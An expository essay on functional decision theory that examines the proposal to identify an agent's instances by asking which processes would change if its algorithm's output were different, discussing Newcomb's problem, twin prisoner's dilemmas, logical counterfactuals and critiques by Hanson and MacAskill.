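# Finding an agent's instances by asking what would change if its algorithm's output were different

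## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, ought to choose, given its beliefs and aims. The two best-known theories treat a choice as a physical act, such as reaching for a box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news. In functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent instead chooses the output of its own decision algorithm and considers everything that depends on that output, wherever it is.

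An agent's algorithm can run in more than one place, so the agent needs a way to tell which physical processes are running it. One proposal is that a process runs the algorithm if and only if the process would behave differently if the algorithm's output were different. But the algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, and there is no agreed way to work out what would happen if a mathematical fact were different.

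### Algorithms and the processes that run them

An algorithm here is a mathematical function or a program, a rule that takes inputs to outputs. Long division is an example. The algorithm itself is abstract, with no mass or location, but its instances are physical processes, such as a schoolchild doing long division on paper or a chip doing the same calculation. Philosophers call algorithms multiply realisable, meaning that very different materials can run the same one.

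*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay by a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, gives some examples. Identical code on two machines computes the same function, barring overflow or a hardware fault. A bubble sort and a quicksort order a list by different steps but can still match in their inputs and outputs. They count as instances of one algorithm if "algorithm" means the input-output function, but as two algorithms if it means the steps. FDT's defenders mostly talk about functions, which suits the test because it concerns how a process would behave, not how it produces that behavior.

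An algorithm's output also depends on its input. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) distinguishes an algorithm, a template such as "multiply by X", from a computation, which is the template with every blank filled in. The computation 678 × 987 has exactly one output, while two machines that multiply correctly will show different outputs if people enter different sums. So "the algorithm's output", in this debate, means what the decision rule yields on a particular input, which consists of specific beliefs, goals and observations.

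### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box, and she left before the agent chose.

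An agent that follows CDT reasons that box B either already contains the million or doesn't. If the chance that box B is full is p, then taking box B alone brings p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. So the agent takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

A follower of EDT takes only box B, because doing so is good news about what is in it. But this reasoning causes trouble in other cases. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, a follower of EDT still gives up smoking and gains nothing by it.

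A follower of FDT also takes only box B, but for another reason. It asks what would be true if its decision process output "one box", and what would be true if it output "both". The predictor based her forecast on an accurate model of that process. If the process outputs "one box", her model almost certainly does too, so box B is full with probability 0.99 and the expected winnings are $990,000. If the process outputs "both", the probability falls to 0.01 and the expected winnings to $11,000. The lesion has no such link to the decision, so the same agent goes on smoking. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, gives a fair summary of FDT, in which the agent decides what its decision function should output, keeping in mind that the same function may be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen".

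People have long disagreed about whether this is the rational way to choose, and a test for instances won't settle that. But anyone who wants to follow FDT needs such a test, because they have to know whether the predictor is tracking the agent's algorithm or merely happens to agree with it. If the agent's decision process has no link to the predictor's forecast, the FDT calculation becomes the CDT calculation. The chance that box B is full then doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the agent takes both boxes. In this example, knowing whether the link exists is worth most of a million dollars.

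### Supposing a different output

To state the difference from CDT precisely, Yudkowsky and Soares use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal intervention. The agent represents the world as a graph, with a variable at each node and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To work out what an act would cause, the agent sets the act's variable to some value, ignores whatever would normally have led to that act, and recalculates only the variables downstream. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to box B, so the contents of box B don't change.

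A logical intervention is the same operation on another kind of variable. The agent's picture now includes nodes for mathematical facts. One of them might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the agent's probability (one hopes) on 7336. Another stands for the output of the agent's own decision function, and arrows run from it both to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast. Set that node to "one box", and the act and the forecast move together. Write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, P for its probabilities and G for its graph, and let E stand for an expected value and "do" for an intervention. The rules are then:

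CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

Levinstein and Soares have a slogan for this in the 2020 journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

The formulas look alike, but the FDT formula requires the agent to suppose something impossible for every option except the one it will take. An arm could have moved the other way, but a function could not have had a different output on the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled 7337. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would be the case if such an impossible supposition were true. Classical logic doesn't help evaluate these statements, because everything follows from a contradiction. In Yudkowsky's 2010 account, it makes sense to suppose the impossible because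 the agent does not yet know which of its options is the possible one.

Mathematicians do something similar. They knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true, and they regarded this as a discovery. Nobody regards "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" as a discovery, though it is just as valid logically. Yudkowsky used the example in 2009 to argue that people already have some understanding of what depends on what in mathematics. The example does suggest this, but it falls well short of a method for working out such dependencies. It also differs from the agent's case, because the truth of the conjecture was unknown, whereas an agent may have a very good idea of what it is about to do.

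Yudkowsky and Soares find that the agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by imagining that it runs a different function. Running a different function is possible, unlike its actual function having a different output. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's actual function, so if the agent imagines a change only in itself, the forecast stays the same and no longer matches the act. To restore the match, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

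Much the same applies to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which adds to a causal model a variable for the decision theory the agent follows. A footnote calls this variable similar in spirit to Levinstein and Soares's variable for the agent's algorithm. An agent could have followed a different theory, so changing the variable doesn't require supposing anything impossible. But whoever draws the model still has to decide whether a predictor's forecast changes with that variable.

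To work out what else changes when a function's output changes, Yudkowsky and Soares first sketch an operator that would take any logical sentence and return the agent's beliefs about a world in which that sentence holds. They admit that it is not clear how to define such an operator. They instead take the graph G as given, so that the agent's inputs include the arrows from mathematical facts to physical events. Pearl had shown how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for the arrows from mathematical facts. They called finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

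### Hanson's question

The worry predates FDT. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who later co-wrote the FDT paper, was working on a forerunner called timeless decision theory. He summarized it as the advice to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you implement, including everywhere else that something runs or simulates it. This assumes that there is such a thing as *the* computation an agent implements.

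In October 2009 the economist Robin Hanson denied this. He pointed out that one can think of any physical object as a program running on data, but can draw the line between program and data in an astronomical number of ways. At one extreme, every object in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in their data, the arrangement of their particles and fields. Someone who took the laws of physics to be their program might choose as if they controlled the motion of everything. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is its own program, with no data, and a person who took their exact state to be their program would choose as if they controlled only that state. Yudkowsky's advice therefore leads to different choices depending on where the line is drawn, and he had given no rule for drawing it.

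Some people in the discussion thought this less damaging than it looks. One asked why the split between program and data couldn't be an input to the theory, as prior probabilities are in other theories. Another argument was that these theories are for agents that people design, and the designers will already have separated program from data. Wei Dai, whose "updateless" theory is another ancestor of FDT, set up the problem this way in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that must choose an output string Y. The AI has access to its own source code S and to a string X of all its memories and sensory data, so it doesn't have to work out what its program is.

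This answers only part of Hanson's objection. An AI that knows its own source code still has to find out which *other* things in the world run it, and those things are brains and machines that can be split in all the ways Hanson describes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't provide a listing of the program in her head, and human agents don't have a listing of their own program either.

Yudkowsky's own reply took a different approach, from which the covariation test developed. He wrote that the agent is uncertain about one mathematical fact, the output of a particular equation. This equation picks out the action with the highest expected utility and refers to its own result. The agent supposes that the equation has a given output and updates its view of the rest of the physical world accordingly. He called talk of similar computations all having the same output just a gloss on this.

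On Yudkowsky's account, the agent works out what else would change if its output were different in almost the same way that a person draws conclusions from a pocket calculator's answer. Someone who types 3 + 3 and sees "6" may take this as a fact about addition, as a fact about circuits of that design, or as evidence that the sum is even. If their logic is sound, these readings will not lead to contradictory predictions about the next calculator. Similarly, the agent does not need to settle which computation it is before working out what else follows from its output.

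Yudkowsky asked for a case where it would matter which computation an agent took itself to be. Somebody offered a prisoner's dilemma between two players whose programs are not quite identical, and asked whether one player should regard itself as controlling both moves or only its own. Yudkowsky answered that an onlooker who partly knew both programs, and who heard what one of them had done, would be just as puzzled about what the other would do. He argued that the difficulty arises in reasoning about mathematics, and that a decision theory faces it only because it relies on such reasoning.

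This is a good but incomplete answer to Hanson, and Yudkowsky acknowledged its limits. He assigned inferring what else follows to a "magic" module, his label for parts of a theory that he knew he did not understand. He also left open what to say about an agent that can only approximate the equation.

The word "almost" also marks an unsolved problem. An onlooker who *observes* a competent decision-maker take an action can infer that it was the best one available. An agent that only *supposes* it takes the action must not infer this, or every option will look best as soon as the agent considers it. Yet the agent should infer that other processes running the same equation take that action as well. Yudkowsky saw two possible repairs but had finished neither. One was to keep deductions about the physical world separate from deductions about which action is better. The other was to give logical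 facts something like a causal order, so that an agent could reset the equation's output without changing the comparison of options that feeds into it. FDT's graph does much the same as this causal order, but Yudkowsky and Soares assume the graph rather than derive it.

### The test

The 2010 paper contains a case that is even closer to the proposal. An agent called Andy faces a predictor who runs a different computation from his. Regardless of what she knows about it, her computation outputs "one box" if Andy's does and "both" if Andy's does. Yudkowsky allows Andy to treat the two computations as a single node in the graph because their outputs match.

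Make a general definition out of this and the result is the covariation test:

*A physical process is an instance of an agent's algorithm if and only if it would behave differently were the algorithm's output different.*

No single paper states the test in those words or under that name. It is a reconstruction from the 2009 reply, the case of Andy, and remarks in the later papers about copies that vary together. It also goes further than the reply, in which Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should infer what else would change but did not say that whatever would change is an instance.

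"If and only if" combines two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. One is that covariation is sufficient, so any process that would behave differently if the algorithm's output were different is an instance. This risks counting too many processes as instances. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who waits to write down whatever a calculator in Paris displays. She would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one, even though she has done no arithmetic.

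The other claim is that covariation is necessary, so something is an instance only if it would have behaved differently had the algorithm's output been different. This requirement should exclude coincidences. Its hard cases are less familiar but easy to invent. A machine might compute the function faithfully, discard the answer and show a blank screen regardless. If only the screen counts as behaviour, the machine fails the test, which seems wrong. A defender of the test will want to count the machine's internal changes too, and must then say which of them are relevant.

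The test also reverses the order of explanation in the FDT literature, where one first judges that two things compute the same function and then concludes that they covary. The test has to start with the covariation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in the conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that because many things can instantiate one function, all its instantiations "will counterfactually co-vary". *When to take one box, when to take two* explains FDT in the same order. It says that the predictor's model incorporates the agent's decision function, and *thus* to imagine a different output is to imagine a different prediction.

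The biconditional alone does not establish which side explains or defines the other. For example, two bodies in contact have the same temperature if and only if no heat flows between them. One can explain the lack of flow by the equal temperatures, or define equal temperature as the lack of flow, as physicists often do. The definition is useful because people can check for heat flow without already knowing the temperatures. The covariation test similarly needs a way to find out what would vary with an algorithm's output without starting from a list of the things that run the algorithm.

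The value of the test depends on that question and on whether the test rules anything out. Hanson's many splits already suggest that it may not. Given enough freedom in how to describe a process, perhaps nearly everything will vary with the output of nearly every algorithm, and a test that everything passes would not help an agent work out what its choice affects.

Circularity looks like a harder problem, judging by FDT's own literature. Levinstein and Soares concede in the journal version that there is "as yet no full theory of counterlogicals [logical counterfactuals] or functional similarity". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* grants the critics both points and tries to manage without either theory, by relying on correspondences between processes that an agent can build and check. In FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, the arrows of the graph contain all the information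 about what would change. They draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the predictor's forecast because they take the predictor to have that function, or an accurate representation of it, in her head. If nobody can give another reason for drawing the arrow, anyone who applies the test to the predictor will get back the judgement they started with.

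## Two calculators and two prisoners

The covariation test is easiest to apply to a pair of pocket calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two of them on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different designs, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them. This is a good inference, though it could fail if a cosmic ray hit a circuit.

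If the sum were 7337, both displays would read 7337, because a working calculator displays whatever the sum is. Both calculators therefore pass the test, and their displays subjunctively depend on addition. Resemblance alone isn't enough to pass. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine that the calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are both pink by coincidence. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because the two colours don't depend on anything in common.

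Calculators don't need a shared history for their displays to match. Most calculators on Earth come from the same engineering tradition, but if humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately and built calculators at opposite ends of the universe, those could agree too.

Yudkowsky had given a sharper argument in 2010, using two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both "transistor by transistor" but hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source says that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and the observer gives each a probability of 50%. The chance that both calculators show 669186 is plainly about 50%. If they were dice, full knowledge of their starting states would make the two results independent, and the chance would be 50% of 50%, or 25%. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia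 shows 669186, and $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Neptune shows 669168, but nobody sensible would pay even ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen.

The physical description of the calculators leaves out whatever links their displays in the observer's mind, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the observer's ignorance, not a physical cause of the displays. An observer who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs wouldn't need it.

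### The twins

Put a decision function in place of addition and the calculators become the prisoners in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
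|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A follower of CDT holds the twin's act fixed and sees that defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each.

A follower of FDT draws a graph with a node for the output of the decision function. Arrows run from this node to her act and her twin's act, and from both acts to the payoff. If she sets the node to "cooperate", both prisoners cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. Neither setting makes the prisoners act differently from each other, so she compares only these two payoffs and cooperates. Both acts change with the node, so both prisoners pass the covariation test, as they should, since they reason identically.

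In an example from *Operationalizing FDT*, a post from March 2026, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and offers each copy a green button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press it, and loses $1 for each copy that does. Changing the function's output to "press" makes all three copies press, for a net gain of $997. A follower of CDT considers changing only its own act, so if it expects the other copies not to press, it concludes that pressing would lose $1. A copy would gain by pressing if exactly one other copy pressed, but this can't happen because identical deterministic copies all do the same thing.

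The agent may not be sure that the other prisoner is her twin. Yudkowsky represents doubt about which computation a process runs by adding a variable that selects which function the process follows. Let q be the probability that the other prisoner follows the agent's function. If he does, cooperating gains the agent $999,000, and if his choice is independent of hers, it costs her $1,000. On these payoffs she should cooperate whenever q is above 1 in 1,000, even if she is very unsure that he follows her function. If mutual cooperation paid $2,000 and a lone defector got $3,000, with the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold would be one half, and she would need a much better idea of who counts as an instance.

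### A program that returns one bit

In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, any program that calls the AI's source code S as a subroutine, or calls another subroutine whose output always equals that of S, will receive the output that the AI chooses. These programs resemble the twins. A subroutine that always returns only the first bit of S's output is harder to classify. Dai counts its behaviour among the logical consequences of the AI's choice.

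The covariation test is ambiguous for this one-bit program. Suppose the AI has four options, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, and chooses 00. The program would have returned 1 instead of 0 had the AI chosen 10, but it would still have returned 0 had the AI chosen 01. The test's wording, "would behave differently were the algorithm's output different", doesn't specify whether a process must respond to every other output or to at least one. The program fails on the first reading and passes on the second. If the AI had only two options, coded 0 and 1, the program would pass on either reading.

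It seems odd to call this program an instance of S. It might run all of S and discard most of the answer, in which case it contains an instance of S. But it might also get its output without running all of S. For example, a device that displays only the last digit of 6288 + 1048 can get the 6 from 8 + 8 and ignore the other columns. Its display covaries partly with the sum, although the device doesn't compute the whole sum.

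The AI should still take the one-bit program into account. If somebody pays out a million dollars whenever the program returns 1, the AI has a good reason to choose 10 or 11. Yudkowsky's early rule for timeless decision theory covered such cases. As quoted in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), the rule includes both every run of the agent's own computation and "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". It thus distinguishes instances from things that depend on the computation without being instances. The covariation test merges the two, so it is a better guide to what an agent's choice affects than to what runs the agent's algorithm.

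Yudkowsky and Soares are imprecise about this too. They define subjunctive dependence as a relation between systems that compute the same function, but they also apply the term to the scribe in Paris and call causal dependence a special case of it.

A stricter test could require a different response to each output. This would exclude the one-bit program when there are four options, but still admit it when there are two. It would also admit any process whose outputs match the agent's one to one, however odd the labels.

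Dai's other example is a subroutine that matches S only on some inputs. A person might reason exactly as the agent does about prisoner's dilemmas but differently about everything else. This person passes the test in a prisoner's dilemma because they carry out the computation that matters to that choice. FDT doesn't require them to run the agent's whole decision function.

### The circle

The test gave the right answer for the calculators and for the twins, but it isn't clear that the test did any of the work. The objection goes like this:

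1. A process passes the test if it would behave differently were the algorithm's output different.
2. Nobody can change the output of a function and watch what happens. People have to consult a graph, setting the node for the function and following the arrows.
3. A process changes in the graph only if a path of arrows leads to it from that node.
4. Whoever drew the graph put in an arrow to a process because they had already judged that it runs the function, or depends on something that does.
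5. So the test passes the processes that somebody had already put on the list.

The first three steps only describe how an intervention works, so a defender of the test has to dispute the fourth, and the examples seem to support it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the agent expects her twin's act to change because the twin computes the same decision function. Dai's AI searches the program that describes its universe for calls to S. In the case of Mongolia and Neptune, the betting argument gives a good reason to include a node for the product, but the observer has already confirmed that both machines are about to multiply.

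A more recent way of drawing the twins shows more clearly where the judgement enters. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give every ordinary variable a partner that represents the rule governing it. For a decision, the partner is the agent's policy. They point out that a causal model must specify how to measure and intervene on each variable. In the twin dilemma, an intervention on the agent's policy can be understood in two ways. It might change the physical result of compiling the source code on the agent's own machine, in which case the twin's policy stays the same and the shared source code is just a common cause of both policies. Or it might change how that source code compiles everywhere, in which case the twin's policy changes as well.

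The local change gives the graph for CDT, and the change everywhere gives the graph for FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal model. They note that Pearl's own notion of causality is the physical one. Changing how the code compiles everywhere requires knowing where it compiles. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent knows this from the start because she can see that her opponent has identical source code, but an agent facing Newcomb's predictor can't see where else her code compiles.

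Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap. They say that an agent who supposes a different output should imagine changes only in the things that depend on it, but they set aside the question of how she does this. They rank learning these dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure that anyone can solve it "in a satisfactory manner within Pearl's framework". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", arguing that without an account of these counterfactuals, nobody can say what it recommends even in its proponents' favourite examples.

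A circular test still gives true answers whenever the person who drew the graph was right, but it can't settle a disagreement. Suppose one person thinks a predictor runs the agent's algorithm and another thinks the predictor merely tends to guess well. Each draws a graph, applies the test, and finds their own opinion confirmed.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent doesn't need to evaluate every impossible supposition, only ones like "How would this predictor's forecast change if my function had a different output?", and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. People probably are good at this, but that is a reason to trust their judgement about predictors, and the covariation test then adds nothing to that judgement.

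### Causal decision theory needs a graph too

A common reply is that CDT is in the same position as FDT, because it takes a description of a problem's causal structure as given. The decision theorist Abram Demski made this reply in comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay, which were published alongside it, and credited it to Yudkowsky. Demski described the two theories as being on "the same level of promissory-note-ness". Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same in a footnote, which treats the logical structure as an input to FDT just as the causal structure is an input to CDT.

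This is a fair defence of FDT as a rule for choosing. The graph G appears in both formulas, and nobody thinks CDT is empty because its formula doesn't come with a list of causes and effects. The defence works less well for the covariation test, which is supposed to help people find out what belongs in the graph.

People can check a causal graph by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe how, in principle, to get the probabilities that CDT needs. An experimenter finds sufficiently similar agents facing the same decision, randomly assigns each of them an act, and records how they fare. The experimenter has to be outside the situation so that a predictor can't foresee the assignment. No such experiment is possible for a function, because nobody can assign a random value to 6288 + 1048. Typing other sums into both calculators and seeing the same answers is excellent evidence that both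 add. But this changes the inputs, and inferring that both "would have shown 7337" still relies on the supposition that the experiment was meant to check.

Demski doubted that physical structure is always the easier kind to learn. Suppose a robot plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot cooperates, so does the copy. Demski suggested that the robot could more easily infer that it directly controls the copy than work out that the two run on separate computers and have no causal link. The usual methods for finding causes weren't designed for uncertainty about logic. They would treat it like any other uncertainty, and would tend to produce the arrows that FDT requires. Demski granted that this would be an "unprincipled accident" and no foundation for the theory.

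The apparent control is also an accident that a better experiment would remove. If the robot chooses its moves by tossing a coin that the simulation doesn't include, the copy stops matching, and the robot correctly concludes that its physical moves have no effect on the copy. If it uses a pseudo-random number generator instead, the copy has the same generator and seed, so the false appearance of control comes back. Yudkowsky had similarly pointed out that pseudo-random numbers are a good way to assign patients to medical treatments, unless an earlier trial on the same patients used the same generator and seed.

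The parity between CDT and FDT therefore seems to fail when it comes to how one learns the graph. Randomising an act would confirm CDT's arrows by disconnecting the act from whatever normally produces it. In FDT, the decision function normally produces the act, and the graph has to include that link, so the same experiment would remove a connection that FDT's arrows represent.

Demski also argued for parity on the grounds that physics is mathematics. If so, supposing a different physical event also means supposing different mathematics, and CDT would eventually need a way to handle logical counterfactuals. A commenter replied that one can describe physics as a system whose state changes over time by fixed rules, and that one can sensibly ask what would follow if the state suddenly changed, even though that change would violate the rules. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

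The covariation test can still be defended more modestly, as a check on consistency. Demski compared logical counterfactuals to the prior probabilities in Bayesian reasoning, which belong to an agent's outlook and aren't facts for it to discover. On this view, an agent that draws arrows to only two of its three copies, though it believes the same things about all of them, has made a mistake. The mistake would show up when the test gave different verdicts on identical machines. This is useful, but it doesn't help an agent that has no idea whether to draw an arrow at all. Demski also conceded that adding more indeterminacy to a theory is still worse than adding less.

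### Reading the graph off the agent's ignorance

*Operationalizing FDT* answers the fourth step of the objection more directly. It proposes getting the graph's arrows from the agent's probabilities for logical facts. A causal graph implies that some variables are independent of each other once the values of certain others are known. So the agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks whether its probabilities obey the independence rules that the guess implies, and revises the guess until they do.

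The calculators show how this could work. Suppose an agent hasn't done the sum 6288 + 1048 and thinks 7336 and 7346 are equally likely. It also thinks each calculator has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it show the wrong one. Before looking, the agent gives the Tokyo calculator a 50% chance of showing 7336. If it sees 7336 in Paris, that chance rises to about 98%, so the displays aren't independent. But if the agent first learns that the sum is 7336, the chance for Tokyo is 99%, and seeing the Paris display doesn't change it. Knowing the sum makes the displays independent, as it should if arrows run from the sum to each of them.

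Other graphs fit these numbers equally well. For example, the same independence would hold in a chain that ran from the Paris display to the sum and then to the Tokyo display. In that chain, changing the sum would change only the Tokyo display, so the Paris calculator would fail the covariation test.

The post's author acknowledges the problem in a footnote and replies that real graphs are rich, so some further variable will probably rule out the wrong arrows. This works for the calculators if we add a variable for a fault in the Paris calculator. Learning of a fault doesn't by itself change what the agent believes about the sum. But once the agent has seen 7336 on the Paris display, it can infer from a fault that the sum must be 7346. When two variables are independent until the agent learns a third, this is a sign that arrows run from both into the third. So the arrow runs from the sum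 to the Paris display, and the chain is wrong.

This reasoning doesn't require anyone to say that the calculators are instances of addition. The agent may have made that judgement earlier, if it expects the displays to agree only because it believes that both machines add. But it could instead have formed the expectation by watching two unlabelled boxes agree on thousands of earlier sums. It would then have evidence for the arrows that doesn't start from a list of instances, which removes at least part of the circularity.

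The method performs worst in the cases FDT is supposed to handle best. If the calculators never make errors, the sum and the two displays always match, so any one of the three fixes the other two. Without errors, we can't tell which way the arrows run, and the right graph and the wrong chains fit equally well. The same problem arises for two deterministic prisoners with identical source code. Yudkowsky had noticed the underlying difficulty in 2010, when he called Bayesian networks, the graphs in question, poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then someone who knows A already has everything needed to settle D. In an ordinary chain of causes, someone who knows only the first link can still learn a lot about the last from the links in between.

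### What the agent has to forget

A related problem arises once the agent is certain that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. A fact with probability 1 is independent of every other fact, so the sum no longer correlates with the calculators' displays, and the agent loses its evidence for the arrows. To recover that evidence, the agent must forget the sum while remembering how the displays relate to it.

*Operationalizing FDT* suggests three ways to do this. The agent might return to an earlier state of its beliefs or erase particular arguments, though the paper gives no specific method for either. Or it might use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them and improves those probabilities as it computes. The agent could then go back to a time step when the inductor hadn't yet settled the sum.

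That makes "an earlier state" more precise but leaves open how early it should be. At a very early step, the inductor may not have learned that the calculators follow arithmetic at all, so its probabilities would not link them. By a late step, it has already learned the answer. The graph could differ from step to step in between, and the post gives no rule for choosing which step to use. In the 2019 comments, Demski also regarded logical induction as real progress on this kind of uncertainty, but said it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the counterfactuals FDT needs.

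The remaining suggestion avoids forgetting by comparing proofs. It is based on a measure of the information two strings share. If K(X) is the length of the shortest program that prints X, then X and Y share K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y), the length saved by printing both with one program. By analogy, two facts are linked if their shortest proofs share structure or, more loosely, if having a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. A proof that the Paris calculator shows 7336 and a proof that the Tokyo calculator does would both contain the addition, so one proof of both facts would be shorter than two separate proofs. The author would extend this to heuristic arguments, since people are often confident of things they can't prove.

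This works even when the agent knows all the facts involved, but shared proof is a crude measure. Much of the working for 6288 + 1048 reappears in 6288 + 1049, yet calculators doing the two sums are not carrying out the same computation. The overlap is also the same in both directions, so by itself it doesn't show which way an arrow should point. Readers of the post asked how the measure could register a negative link, where one fact makes another less likely, given that a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. The author wants to check that the resulting graphs match intuition before relying on them.

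The agent may also have to disregard things it has observed. Suppose the first prisoner learns that her twin has already cooperated. If she holds that fixed, nothing she supposes about her own function will change the twin's act, so the twin fails the covariation test only because she learned what the twin did. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary causes, because an act's effects come after it and nobody has observed them yet.

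The post's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. If rescue is worth 1,000 and payment costs 1, a traveller whose algorithm pays gets 999, and one whose algorithm refuses gets nothing. But a traveller who is already in town and holds that fact fixed counts only the cost of paying. In the post's proposal, the agent therefore forgets every observation downstream of its output before it supposes a different output. Yudkowsky gave a similar rule in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent that already knows some consequences of its output should "recompute what they would have been" had the output been different.

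The agent could handle facts *upstream* of its output by cutting the arrows that lead into its decision node, as Pearl does, or it could leave those arrows in place. The post's author finds it unclear which is better, but the covariation test seems to require cutting them. In the smoking lesion problem from the debate over EDT, if the agent leaves the arrow from the lesion in place, then supposing that it doesn't smoke lowers the probability that it has the lesion. The lesion "would be different" if the output were, so the test would absurdly count it as an instance of the agent's algorithm.

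The author calls the smoking case extremely confusing and doesn't try to resolve it. One reason is that the answer may depend on which part of its algorithm an agent identifies with, which is close to what Robin Hanson asked in 2009. The method also begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the author says a proper formalisation would eliminate. Checking the guess against the agent's probabilities can expose a bad one, which the bare covariation test can't do. But two people who start from different guesses, or who forget different amounts, could both pass every check and still disagree about whether the prisoner in the next room is an instance.

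## A calculator that reverses the sign

The calculators in Paris and Tokyo display their answers in the same way, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that don't. The foreign one is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours wouldn't and leaves it out when ours would show it. If somebody types 6288 + 1048 into both, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. Are they running the same algorithm?

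Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the foreigners mean by "−". If they mean what we mean, their calculator adds the numbers and then negates the answer, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If they instead write "−" in front of positive numbers and leave negative ones unmarked, both calculators add, and only the notation differs. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, with "no deeper fact" about whether they run the same algorithm.

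He then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor fully simulates the agent, whether she has run the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the simulation's symbols, and he thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

### What the test settles

The covariation test doesn't require us to interpret the minus sign. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, our calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one would show −7337. The foreign display would change however we read the minus sign, so the foreign calculator passes. A commenter in a 2026 online argument about FDT similarly argued that the two run the same algorithm because knowing what one shows helps you work out what the other shows. The commenter admitted that nobody would notice the help with a sum this easy.

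The two readings differ in how the change reaches the display. If the foreign calculator adds, one arrow runs from the sum to its display. If it adds and then negates, the graph also needs a node for the negated sum, with an arrow from the sum to that node. Anyone who supposes that the sum is 7337 must then suppose that its negative is −7337, not −7336. This seems safe to assume, but it adds another arrow between mathematical facts, and nobody has a general method for drawing such arrows.

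So the test answers only part of the objection. It doesn't determine whether the foreign calculator computes a sum or the negative of a sum, and MacAskill may well be right that no fact settles this. But the test shows that FDT's advice need not be arbitrary as a result. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know whether box B would be full if it took only that box, and it can know this without knowing the correct description of what the predictor's computer was doing.

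MacAskill anticipated this kind of defence. He says in passing that the same problem would affect any account of when one process subjunctively depends on another, even if the two run different algorithms. The calculator example is poor evidence for this, because the dependence holds under both readings. His stronger evidence is the possibility that some far-fetched reading would match the agent's algorithm to the US economy. The calculator example doesn't settle that, because nobody doubts that both calculators do arithmetic.

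### *Une boîte*

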